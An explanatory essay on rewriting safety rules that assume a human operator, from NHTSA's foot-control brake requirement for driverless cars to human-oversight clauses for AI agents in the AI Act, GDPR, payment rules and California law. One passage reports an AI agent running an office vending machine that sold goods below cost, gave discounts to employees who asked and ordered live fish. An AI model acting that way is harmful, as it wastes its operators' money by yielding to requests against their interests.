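# Writing safety standards for AI agents when existing rules assume a human operator

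## How safety rules came to assume a human operator

In February 1995 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued a new brake standard for passenger cars. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135 requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres. It also requires that the service brakes, the ones used in ordinary driving, "shall be activated by means of a foot control." A car built without a pedal because no human will drive it therefore cannot comply, however well it stops. The requirement was still in *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in August 2026, though NHTSA had proposed in June to lift it for vehicles without manual controls.

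According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing on the June proposal, the people who drafted that sentence in 1995 assumed that each vehicle would have a human driver. They did not write it to keep driverless cars off the road. In its December 2025 *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA acknowledges that it wrote its standards in general on the same assumption.

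Lawmakers now face a similar difficulty with AI agents, software that carries out tasks largely by itself. Many of the rules that apply to agents require a person to approve or supervise what the software does. US vehicle regulators have spent about a decade adapting their rules to cars with no steering wheel or pedals, and their work shows in detail how rules can depend on a human operator and what it takes to remove that dependence.

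### How US vehicle rules work

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, usually called the Safety Act, in 1966. The Act created NHTSA and required it to set minimum performance standards for vehicles and their equipment, known as the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). Every new vehicle must meet the standards that apply to its type. The first, on seat belts, took effect on 1 March 1967. Standards numbered in the 100s cover avoiding crashes, and those in the 200s cover protecting people during them.

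Congress wanted NHTSA to set the required results and leave the engineering to manufacturers. The foot-control clause fits poorly with that aim because it names a piece of equipment. NHTSA concedes that it cannot always foresee new technology and that the way it drafts standards sometimes creates unintended barriers.

The Act also restricts what NHTSA may put into a standard. Under the United States Code's *Standards* (2018) provision, each standard must meet the need for motor vehicle safety, be practicable, and use objective terms. NHTSA explains the last two conditions in *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), an early request for comment on cars without manual controls. "Practicable" covers both technology and cost. "Objective" means that identical tests in identical conditions must produce identical results, and that compliance must rest on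 scientific measurement rather than opinion. NHTSA therefore could not require a car to "brake safely" and leave an inspector to judge.

The demand for objective terms partly explains why a brake standard assumes a driver's foot. For two laboratories to get the same result from the same car, the drafters have to control everything that might vary. Standard No. 135 sets limits on the air temperature, the wind, the slope of the track and the temperature of the brakes before each stop, and it specifies the grip of the road surface. It also has to specify how hard the tester applies the brakes. Drivers in 1995 braked with a pedal, so the drafters wrote the test in terms of force on the pedal.

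In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets every applicable safety standard, and no official approves it before it goes on sale. NHTSA periodically tests vehicles to check that they comply. When it issued the brake standard in the Federal Register (1995), the agency contrasted this system with European "type approval", in which a government examines a prototype and the maker's calculations and then accepts or rejects the design. A US maker doesn't have to run the official test itself, but it must take reasonable care to establish that the vehicle would pass if NHTSA ran it, and it may not issue a certificate that it has reason to know is false. The US system leaves little room to argue about whether a car is safe enough in some broader sense. If a standard requires a pedal and the car has none, the maker must fit one or ask for an exemption.

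A vehicle can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so NHTSA has a separate power to investigate safety defects and oversee recalls. Sidley points out that many investigations and recalls start from a defect rather than a breach of a standard. This power matters a great deal for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task on a sustained basis. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, its announcement of the June 2026 proposal, NHTSA says it will keep using this power against unsafe ADS behaviour while it develops performance requirements for automated driving.

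Until those requirements exist, a maker can put an ADS into a car with a steering wheel, pedals and ordinary seats and certify it without meeting any federal standard for how the software drives. NHTSA noted in 2019 that the standards neither address the self-driving ability of an ADS nor forbid one. But if the maker removes only the wheel and pedals from the same car, it can no longer certify it. The drafters regulated the equipment and assumed a competent driver. Deleting the references to a driver makes such a car lawful, but does not establish that whatever replaced the driver is competent.

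### Three places where a human appears in a rule

A safety rule can assume a human operator in its definitions, its equipment requirements, or its test procedures. The brake standard does so in all three.

The definition that causes the most trouble is outside the brake standard, in the list of terms that applies to the whole set of standards. As reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, the list defines a driver as the person in the vehicle who sits "immediately behind the steering control system". Software is not an occupant, so it cannot meet this definition, and in a car with no steering control, nobody can. Clauses that rely on the word then have no one to refer to. Standard No. 135, for instance, requires a brake warning light in clear view of the driver, which does not specify a location when the car has no driver.

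When NHTSA revised its terms in 2022, it kept the old definition and added one for "manually operated driving controls." *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), an NHTSA proposal on gear displays, describes these as controls that an occupant can use for sustained steering or control of speed, whether or not the occupant is using them at the time. The agency can now write an exception for vehicles that lack such controls without deciding whether a computer counts as a driver.

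A search for pedals and steering wheels would miss other definitions that assume a human driver. The brake standard describes a power-assist unit as a device that reduces the muscular force a driver must apply. Its "lightly loaded" test weight is that of the empty vehicle plus 180 kilograms, including the driver and instruments.

The assumption of a human driver is easier to see in the equipment clauses. Besides the foot control, the standard requires a parking brake that works by hand or foot and a warning when brake fluid or pressure drops badly. On a car whose brakes are not divided into independent subsystems, the warning must include the words "STOP—BRAKE FAILURE" in capitals at least 6.4 millimetres high. The drafters chose those words and that letter size for a person who could read the message and stop the car.

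Two disputes in the 1995 rulemaking, both recorded in the Federal Register, concerned how someone able to act on a brake fault would learn of it. Several carmakers asked to indicate worn brake linings with an international symbol instead of words. NHTSA allowed the symbol only alongside words because it doubted that American drivers would understand it. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted every car to have a wear alarm inside the cabin because owners would not look at the linings from outside. NHTSA instead let carmakers choose between an alarm and a means of inspection. Removing the driver removes the person meant to read the warning, but somebody or something still has to find out that the brakes are failing.

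In the test procedure, the human comes in by way of the pedal. For the basic stopping test, the tester brings the car to 100 km/h, shifts to neutral and brakes with a pedal force of no more than 500 newtons, or about 112 pounds. The tester makes six stops, and at least one must be within 70 metres. A car too slow to reach the test speed gets a limit from a formula, in which *V* is the speed in km/h and *S* the distance in metres:

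S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

At 100 km/h this gives 10 + 60 = 70 metres. The first term equals the distance a car covers in 0.36 seconds at its starting speed, which allows time for the brakes to take hold. The second corresponds to a steady deceleration of about 6.4 metres per second squared. Neither term includes the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and move a foot, because the eCFR text defines stopping distance as starting when force reaches the brake control. The limit therefore suits a computer as well as a person. The test assumes a human only in that it starts with a push on a pedal. A related test of which wheels lock first already lets a mechanical actuator press the pedal in place of the driver, though the procedure still requires a pedal.

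Equipment clauses and test procedures obstruct a new design in different ways, and NHTSA treated them as separate problems in 2019. A clause that requires a pedal prohibits a car without one. A test that starts with a push on a pedal does not itself prohibit such a car, but nobody can use that test to show that the car stops within the limit, even if it easily does. Repealing the foot-control clause without changing the tests would permit a car whose braking NHTSA could not check.

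### AI agents and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or making payments, with little or no human input at each step. A chatbot might draft an email for its user to send, whereas an agent can send the email itself, read the reply and act on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that people and companies widely use agents to produce software, conduct business and automate everyday personal tasks.

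The same article describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office, choosing stock, setting prices and managing the inventory. The machine lost money. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic later repeated the trial with better models and oversight tools, and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have advanced since then, but the example remains useful because the losses built up over many small decisions, and a person could have stepped in at several points.

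Writers on oversight name those points by their relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens, so the order for live fish would have waited until someone approved or rejected it. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene but does not approve each action, so the order would have gone out unless the person watching noticed and cancelled it. A human over the loop sets the terms in advance and reviews the results later. For the vending machine, that might mean setting a monthly budget and a list of permitted goods, then checking the accounts. Writers use this last term less consistently than the other two.

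These arrangements require different things of the person. Approving every action takes time, and the agent can go no faster than its approver. Watching the agent takes sustained attention, and it fails if the person notices a problem too late. Setting limits beforehand takes foresight, and nobody thinks to exclude things like live fish.

Rules for AI often require one of these arrangements, and some critics say the rules have the same flaw as the vehicle standards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that much existing regulation assumes a system affects the world only through its human users, and that AI agents break this assumption. They consider the oversight provisions of the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted before agents came into wide use, a poor fit for systems that work largely without people. NHTSA has been harsher about some of its own rules. In a January 2026 Federal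 Register notice, it compared requirements that no longer serve a safety purpose to the appendix and wisdom teeth, and invited the public to identify them.

Requiring a human to approve an AI agent's actions is only loosely comparable to requiring a foot control for the brakes. A brake pedal passes on a decision that someone has already made, whereas a person who approves a payment is there to make the decision, or at least to catch a bad one. Lawmakers may require that person because they do not yet trust the machine, while the drafters of the 1995 foot-control rule had no automated driver in mind. The fact that an agent can pay an invoice without approval does not show that it should. Even so, a required click may protect no one if the approver lacks the time or information to judge. The mismatch that Gardhouse and colleagues describe could therefore be a reason to change the rule or a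 reason to hold back the agent. The choice depends on whether the rule's drafters named a human merely because one had always been there, as with the foot control, or because the human does something that still needs doing.

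## Listing every clause that depends on a human

Regulators have to find the clauses that name a human before they can judge why each one does. NHTSA began looking in August 2015, when it hired the Volpe Center, a research arm of the US Department of Transportation, to identify the safety standards that might obstruct automated vehicles or unusual interiors. Volpe published its review in March 2016, and NHTSA reprinted the summary in a January 2018 request for comment.

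Volpe's reviewers went through the standards twice. On the first pass they looked for explicit or implied references to a human driver: the word itself, the driver's seating position, controls within a driver's reach, displays in a driver's view, and anything a driver works by hand or foot. For the second pass they made up 13 automated vehicles, ranging from cars with limited automation to vehicles that no occupant could drive, and compared the standards with each one. *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Blanco, Chaka and colleagues, 2020), the first volume of a follow-up study, describes the most extreme design, which had no windscreen, mirrors or headlights and let passengers watch the road or other content on large video screens.

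The imaginary vehicles exposed problems that a word search could miss. For example, Volpe listed the standard that limits how far other parts of a car may push into the windscreen in a crash. Such a rule can cause difficulty for a vehicle with no windscreen even if it doesn't mention a driver.

Volpe flagged 32 of 63 standards as possible obstacles to certifying a fully self-driving vehicle without driver controls. For automated vehicles of conventional design, it flagged only two, the brake standard and the standard on theft and rollaway. The second requires a key, and the reviewers were unsure whether a code sent from a smartphone app would count as one. They deliberately flagged any standard that needed a closer look, so some of the 32 might have turned out to be harmless. Even so, the jump from two to 32 shows that most of the difficulty came from removing the controls and redesigning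 the cabin rather than from the software.

### Reading "driver" as software

In November 2015, while Volpe was working, Google asked NHTSA to interpret the existing standards for a car it was developing with no steering wheel or pedals. Google wanted to certify the car without waiting for new standards, and it offered three readings. NHTSA could treat "driver" as meaningless in such a car and the clauses that mention one as inapplicable, treat the software as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position, whether or not the person sitting there could control anything.

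In its reply of 4 February 2016, NHTSA (2016) started from the second reading. It reasoned that because no occupant could drive Google's car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving." But it warned that this did not settle the matter, because an agency's interpretation can explain what a rule means but cannot change the rule's clear language. NHTSA also held that it could not read a standard as allowing certification unless it had a test or some other means to verify that the car complied.

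The letter ends with two tables of about 50 entries, and NHTSA's reading gave Google an immediate way to comply with roughly a dozen of them. Most of these use "driver" only to name a place on the car. Standard No. 110, for example, requires a placard with tyre information on the driver's side pillar, and NHTSA let Google put it on the left. It did the same for the pillars, doors and sills that technicians use as landmarks in crash tests. Standard No. 207 requires a seat for the driver, which software does not need. Google could also comply with the requirement on brake wear. NHTSA could not verify an alarm that warned only the software, but the brake standard also accepts a means of inspecting the linings from outside.

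More often, NHTSA accepted the software as the driver but had no way to test whether the car met the standard. Standard No. 101 requires controls the driver can operate and warning lights the driver can see. In Google's car, "seeing" a warning light would mean receiving an electronic signal, and NHTSA had no procedure for checking that. The rear visibility standard posed a harder version of the same problem. Google wanted credit for sensors that gave the software at least as much information as mirrors and a camera display give a person. NHTSA agreed that the information could go to the software, but it had no criteria for deciding how much was enough. Part of the existing test procedure also starts from the position of the driver's eyes, which software doesn't have.

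The remaining clauses were obstacles because of their wording, such as the brake standard's requirement for a foot control. The lighting standard requires a headlamp switch operated by a movement of the driver's "hand or foot" and a turn signal that the driver can cancel with a manual control. Google explained that its turn signal cancelled itself according to the position of the steering rack, much as an ordinary car's does. NHTSA agreed that this appeared to be what it would have intended for a car with no steering wheel, but it refused Google's request because it could not remove the manual control requirement through interpretation. The stability control standard was an obstacle because its test measures the angle of the steering wheel in degrees. NHTSA confirmed in the same letter that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

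Small differences in wording therefore had large effects. One clause in the rollaway standard requires that the service brake "be depressed" before the car can shift out of park. It does not specify what must depress the brake, so NHTSA thought software might satisfy it, subject to more information and a suitable test. The brake standard requires a foot control, so Google could not have met it by providing more information.

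The letter covered only the design that Google had described, and NHTSA reserved the right to change its mind. NHTSA had taken the position that a maker cannot validly certify a car when the agency has no suitable test. By 2018 it was asking the public whether that position was correct. Zoox, a robotaxi company, later certified a vehicle without manual controls based on its own interpretation of the standards.

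### From a list of problems to a list of repairs

After listing the clauses, a regulator still has to work out what to write instead. In 2017 NHTSA commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to do this, and the researchers produced what they called technical translations. Blanco and colleagues define a translation as a change to a rule or test so that it requires the same basic engineering performance without depending on manual controls. The researchers offered options and left the policy choices to NHTSA.

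For each standard, a specialist read the regulation, NHTSA's laboratory procedures and any outside documents the regulation incorporates. The lighting standard refers to 17 such documents. The specialist then coded each provision 0 if the team considered a translation and did not make one, 1 if the translation was straightforward, and 2 if further research might help. Other experts, carmakers and interested organisations reviewed the results. In the first volume, most of the wording in the crash-avoidance standards received a 0 or a 1, while many of the test procedures received a 2.

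The team also sorted the problems into themes, such as references to the driver, warning lights and use of the brakes, so that similar clauses in different standards would get similar treatment. One rule was to keep any wording that already worked. The rollaway test, for instance, tells the tester to drive the vehicle down a slope and stop it with the brakes. Blanco and colleagues left that sentence unchanged because it does not specify who or what does the driving, although Volpe's method might have flagged it for mentioning driving and braking. Where a clause on gear shifting began "After the driver has activated the vehicle's propulsion system", they could remove the mention of the driver and say only that the system is active.

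The study describes several kinds of barrier, and the simplest is a reference to a part that the vehicle lacks. The motorcycle brake standard limits the force a rider may apply in a test to 200 newtons on a hand control and to 350 or 500 newtons on a foot control, depending on the type of motorcycle. The fourth volume of *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Stowe, Kizyma and colleagues, 2025) explains that these limits ensure that riders of differing strength can all stop safely. For a motorcycle that rides itself, it suggests requiring only enough braking input to meet the stopping distance, because the manufacturer can build an actuator as strong as the brakes need.

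A missing part can also matter when a rule uses it to position another part. The top edge of a school bus's folding stop sign must be within six inches vertically of the bottom of the first passenger window behind the driver's window. A driverless bus might not have a driver's window, so Stowe and colleagues proposed measuring from the frontmost passenger window. A bus manufacturer advised them against using height above the ground, since floor heights vary even among one maker's buses.

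Other clauses require equipment that may no longer have a purpose, such as a rear-view mirror in a vehicle whose software uses cameras. Some tests cannot be run as written. The standard example is the stability test, which specifies a steering-wheel angle. The team later tried replacement methods for braking and stability tests on real vehicles.

No single fix suited every warning light. For each one, the team asked what information it conveys, how, to whom, and what that person should then do. They came up with ten options for where the information might go, including to the software alone, to every seat, to a maintenance screen in the cabin, and nowhere. The last option could suit a light that reminds a driver that the turn signal is still on, since software that controls the signal should already have that information unless something has broken.

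In January 2018 NHTSA expected the project to develop alternatives for many of the problem standards within 12 months, but the first volume, covering 12 standards, did not appear until April 2020. The second volume covered 18 standards and appeared in January 2021, the third covered 28 and appeared in July 2025, and the fourth covered 23 and appeared in December 2025. The fourth volume's documentation page describes it as a draft of March 2023, so a good part of the delay seems to have come after the researchers had written up their work.

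NHTSA describes the whole project as a study of 81 standards, but the lists in its December 2025 notice contain 63 different ones. The other 18 entries are the general definitions and 17 second or third reviews of the same standards, mostly to consider new tests or rear-facing seats. When NHTSA released the final volume, more than ten years after hiring Volpe, it asked the public whether new products and business models had affected the scope of the work.

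A regulator can start amending the parts it understands before the list is complete, provided that it settles the shared terms early. NHTSA's final rule *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* amended the agency's crash-protection standards in March 2022, while the study was still going on. According to Stowe and colleagues, the rule included several definitions that the first volume had addressed.

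The study has limits as a model for other fields. Its researchers had not verified that their options were legal, and they disclose that most of the stakeholders they consulted came from industry rather than public interest groups. More importantly, they used "regulatory barrier" to mean only one that was unintended and unnecessary. That definition made sense for a brake pedal, but applying it to AI agents would mean deciding in advance that each human check was a mistake.

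### The same inventory for AI agents

The rules that affect AI agents are spread across several bodies of law, and no single agency is responsible for all of them. Six provisions, four European and two Californian, show most of the ways such rules involve a person. They are a sample, chosen because they cover activities that agents already work in or near.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, a category based mainly on how a system is used. Software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness usually qualifies, but an agent that orders office supplies does not. Providers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and halt it with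 a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

The general duty does not require anyone to approve each action. A human on the loop can satisfy it if the oversight is effective, though the Act does not define "effective". This weakens one part of the complaint by Gardhouse and colleagues that the Act's oversight provisions suit agents poorly, because the text leaves room for an agent to act without asking. Another part still holds, because an agent may take hundreds of steps while its overseer reads one report, and the Act does not specify how much of that activity a person must be able to follow.

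The same article is far more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Like the foot control requirement, this clause specifies the means, including the number of people, but its drafters deliberately required human involvement.

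Under the 2024 text, most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The original version of the Act gives only the original date, so anyone checking whether a system must already comply should use the current consolidated text.

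Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The absence of a human triggers this rule. It applies if a bank's agent refuses loans by itself, but generally not if a loan officer really decides with the agent's help.

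A company may still let software decide alone if a contract makes that necessary, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, so the agent can make the decision first as long as a human is available to intervene afterwards.

European authorities have tried to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by adding a token human. Guidance that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018 requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An agent that only makes recommendations may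 therefore be making automated decisions under the law. The Commission's November 2025 proposals would reword Article 22 to make it clearer that companies can use the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision.

**Payments.** Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a bank must generally apply "strong customer authentication" when a customer starts an electronic payment. The customer must supply at least two independent elements from different categories: something only the customer knows (such as a password), something only the customer possesses (such as a phone), and something the customer is (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the technical rules tie the approval to a specific amount and payee, and the bank must make the customer aware of both. In effect, these rules require a human in the loop for each payment.

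The elements exist to show that the customer is taking part, so handing them all to an agent would defeat the purpose, even though an agent could in practice hold a password and read a code sent to a phone. The exemptions are more useful for agents. A bank may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, within a cap of either €100 in total or five payments in a row, and for a series of equal payments to the same payee. A customer can also authorise a merchant once to collect later payments. These exemptions suit small purchases and subscriptions, but none fits well when an agent compares several shops and then spends €200 at a new one. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a replacement regulation in November 2025, with a long transition, so the rules based on the 2015 directive still govern payments in December 2026.

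California's Senate Bill 1120 has applied to health insurers since January 2025. Insurers may use AI, including agents, when reviewing requests for treatment, for example to assemble the file. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

California's privacy agency took a different approach in regulations that came into effect in January 2026. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must generally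 let people opt out, though in some cases they can instead offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

| Clause | What the human must do | Where the human appears | Can an agent comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, general duty | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Control | It can act without approval of each step if people can oversee it effectively |
| AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Two people separately confirm each match | Control | It can propose a match but cannot confirm one |
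| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision or, under some exceptions, review it on request | Definition of the decisions covered; control | It can decide alone only under an exception |
| Payment Services Directive, strong authentication | Prove identity and approve the amount and payee | Definition; control | It can prepare a payment, and can complete one only under an exemption or prior mandate |
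| California Senate Bill 1120 | A licensed clinician decides on medical necessity | Control | It can assist but cannot refuse care |
| California privacy regulations | Interpret the output, weigh other information and be able to change the result | Definition; control | It can decide if the business offers the required opt-out or appeal |

Google's solution would not work for most of these clauses. NHTSA could read "driver" as software because the word describes a role, even though the formal definition refers to an occupant. But "natural person" means a human being, as opposed to a company, and a "licensed physician" is someone who holds a licence. No regulator could plausibly read either term as an AI agent, so lawmakers would have to amend the text.

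However, none of the six provisions excludes agents altogether. Unlike a car without a brake pedal, which could not be sold, an agent can do most of the work and hand over to a person at the point the law specifies. The rule takes up that person's time and labour. Whether this is justified depends on how much the person contributes, which cannot be determined from the wording of the clause.

None of the six provisions in the table includes a test of whether the human's part in the process works. The brake standard, by contrast, comes with a stopping test, and NHTSA would not let Google certify compliance with clauses that the agency could not check. Of the six, the payment rules come closest to including such a test. A tester can change the amount after the customer has approved it and check that the approval becomes invalid, but this does not establish whether the customer read the amount.

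### Duties that no clause mentions

Even a complete inventory covers only what drafters wrote down. Vehicle standards require many warning lights but, as Blanco and colleagues note, do not regulate how the driver responds to them. To find out what drivers should do about a failed turn signal, the researchers had to consult the owner's manuals for a Ford Fusion and a Toyota Camry, which both recommend checking for a burned-out bulb.

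The school bus standard has a larger gap. Someone the Virginia Tech team consulted while translating the clauses on the folding stop sign asked how a driverless bus would know when to put the sign out for children getting on or off. Stowe and colleagues replied that the standard covers the signal, not the decision to stop. They acknowledged that human drivers now judge whether it is safe and necessary to stop and open the doors, and that a driverless bus might still need a human supervisor.

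Office work has many duties of this kind. A clerk who notices that a supplier changed its bank details the day before sending a large invoice may call to ask why, though no rule requires it. A company that gives the job to an agent could comply with every clause in the table without that call ever being made.

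## Working out what each human control was for

Once a regulator has found a clause that names a human, it must work out what safety need that person met and what happens to the need when the person leaves. The need may disappear because only a human driver had it. It may pass to the machine, which must then meet it by other means. Or it may pass to another person, such as a passenger, a mechanic or someone watching from an office. The regulator can delete the clause without replacing it only in the first case. Otherwise, it must write a replacement or rely on another legal power to cover the need.

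NHTSA works through the same questions, without using these terms, in its 2026 proposals to amend five standards. It also has a legal reason to do so, because a 1983 Supreme Court decision requires an agency to give a reasoned analysis when it rescinds a requirement. NHTSA lost that case, which concerned its attempt to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. MEMA (2026), a trade association of more than 900 vehicle suppliers, cites the decision in its comments on one of the proposals.

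All five changes depend on whether a car has manually operated driving controls. A car with both an ADS and a steering wheel would still have to meet every existing requirement, since a person could drive it. All five changes were still proposals when NHTSA published *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) on 31 July. NHTSA (2026) had by then extended the comment period on the brake proposal to 26 August.

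### Gear displays and windscreen wipers

Standard No. 102 requires a display of the gear positions in the driver's view whenever the transmission is out of park or someone could shift it. The display is meant to stop drivers from choosing the wrong gear or forgetting which one they are in, mistakes that can make a car accelerate unexpectedly. NHTSA reasons that in a car only software can drive, the automated driving system does the shifting and already stores the gear position. The agency also decided that passengers and people nearby would gain nothing from the display, because they could not use the current gear to predict what the car will do next.

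Part of the original need remains, since software could still select reverse by mistake and hit someone. But a gear display on the dashboard would not prevent that, so deleting the requirement removes no protection. NHTSA would lift only the display clause and leave the rest of the standard in force.

Standard No. 103 requires a system that defrosts and demists the windscreen, and Standard No. 104 requires powered wipers and a washer. NHTSA (2026) explains that both rest on the assumption that a person needs a clear view through the glass to drive safely. It proposes that neither standard apply to cars without manual controls. Makers could still fit wipers for the passengers' comfort, or use the car's cameras to show the road on screens.

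However, the same proposal identifies two needs that remain without a driver, though it proposes no test for either. The car still has to perceive the road, and NHTSA warns that a failure to monitor its sensors or clear obstructions from them could be a safety defect. Passengers also have to get out without stepping into traffic, and the agency expects manufacturers to help them do so by letting them see outside or by using sensors to warn them of hazards.

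In *CR Comments on FMVSS 103 and 104 for ADS* (2026), Consumer Reports accepts that the original reason for the rules may not apply to these cars, but argues that removing the driver "shifts" the visibility problem to the car's sensors. It wants NHTSA to set measurable requirements for how well an ADS perceives its surroundings in fog, rain, snow, frost and dirt. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a federal "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. The parts suppliers' association MEMA, whose members make both wipers and sensor systems, supports the exception but also encourages NHTSA to consider a performance-based approach to cleaning and monitoring sensors that leaves the technical solution to manufacturers.

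The current defrosting rule, written for human drivers, is far more exact than anything NHTSA has proposed for sensors. In a test at about −18 °C, the defroster must clear 80% of the most important area of the windscreen within 20 minutes and 95% of a larger area within 40. For a frosted camera, the manufacturer has only a general duty to avoid unreasonable safety risks.

Still, keeping the old rules would not close the gap, because a wiper that clears the windscreen does nothing for a sensor on the roof. The objection is therefore a better argument for writing a new standard than for keeping the wipers. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first of them by the end of the Trump administration, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. That could be as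 late as January 2029, and until then NHTSA must rely on its power to act against defects to ensure that sensors stay clear.

### The tyre placard and the brake warning light

The tyre placard is a simpler case because its information is for whoever looks after the tyres, whether or not that person drives the car. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposes that a car with no driver's side may carry the placard on the left, as the agency told Google in 2016. A maker could also ask NHTSA to approve a different location. This could be useful because "left" depends on which end of the vehicle is the front, and some robotaxis can drive in either direction.

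The changes to the gear display, wipers, defrosters and placard have industry support, including from the Consumer Technology Association (CTA). The brake proposal has met more resistance, and its warning light is harder to classify.

The brake warning light must currently be in clear view of the driver. In a car without manual controls, occupants would have to be able to see it from every designated seat, according to law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Sidley reports NHTSA's reasoning that passengers need the information to decide "whether and how to use the vehicle." The requirement would become broader because passengers would need the information that the driver needs now.

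In an ordinary car, the same light also comes on when the parking brake is applied. Crowell & Moring note that NHTSA would drop this function for cars without manual controls, because the ADS monitors and operates the parking brake itself. The light served two purposes, and the agency could separate them only by asking what the driver did with each message.

It is less clear what a passenger could do with a brake warning. A driver who sees one can slow down and pull over. A passenger who sees one before setting off can refuse the ride, but once the car is moving, the passenger depends on it to respond. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle and law enforcement administrators, wants manual brakes kept for first responders. It also points out that NHTSA takes no position on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop. For now, the proposal would warn passengers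 without guaranteeing them any way to act on the warning during a journey.

A lamp is also no use to a blind passenger, even if it is visible from every seat. The 1995 standard was written for a driver, who could not have been blind. In February 2026, before the brake proposal came out, the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB, 2026) urged that certain indicators now shown only to drivers should also reach blind passengers. NHTSA has asked whether app notifications or other alerts inside the car might work better than a light. An alert that a phone can read aloud would meet the foundation's concern. When a need passes from the driver to someone else, the regulator has to consider what that person can see and do.

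TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the brake proposal. It argues that enforceable standards for driverless cars should come before their deployment, and it rejects amending old standards to accommodate untested technology. Withdrawal would do little about most of the driverless cars now on US roads, which still have steering wheels and pedals and so can already comply with the brake standard. The argument is stronger for cars without those controls, because their makers currently need an exemption, and NHTSA can attach conditions to it, such as reporting incidents. Those conditions would not apply to makers that no longer needed an exemption.

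### What drivers did without a vehicle standard

On 8 July 2026 Morrison wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a need missing from all five proposals. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month. Axios identified the main target as Waymo, which had driverless operations in 11 US cities, in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

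Human drivers must not impede first responders, and NHTSA notes in the letter that those who do face fines and even jail. The duty comes from laws that govern drivers' conduct, so a search of the federal standards, which govern the vehicle, would not have found it. Lawmakers also had no need to list the abilities the duty depends on, such as recognising smoke, because practically everyone who can drive already has them. When software replaces the driver, engineers have to build those abilities, and somebody has to check that they have done so.

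A recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows how much the driver had been doing. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on 20 June an empty Zoox vehicle met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it in reverse, and firefighters afterwards put out cones that closed two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events. It recalled all 105 vehicles running the software and promised an update to improve their detection of heavy smoke.

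Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before Morrison's letter, after talks with NHTSA that began in late June. Zoox filed the recall on the date of the letter, and the public learned of it on 17 July from coverage such as Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Because the decision came before the letter, the smoke incident is better evidence of the problem Morrison described than of the letter's effect.

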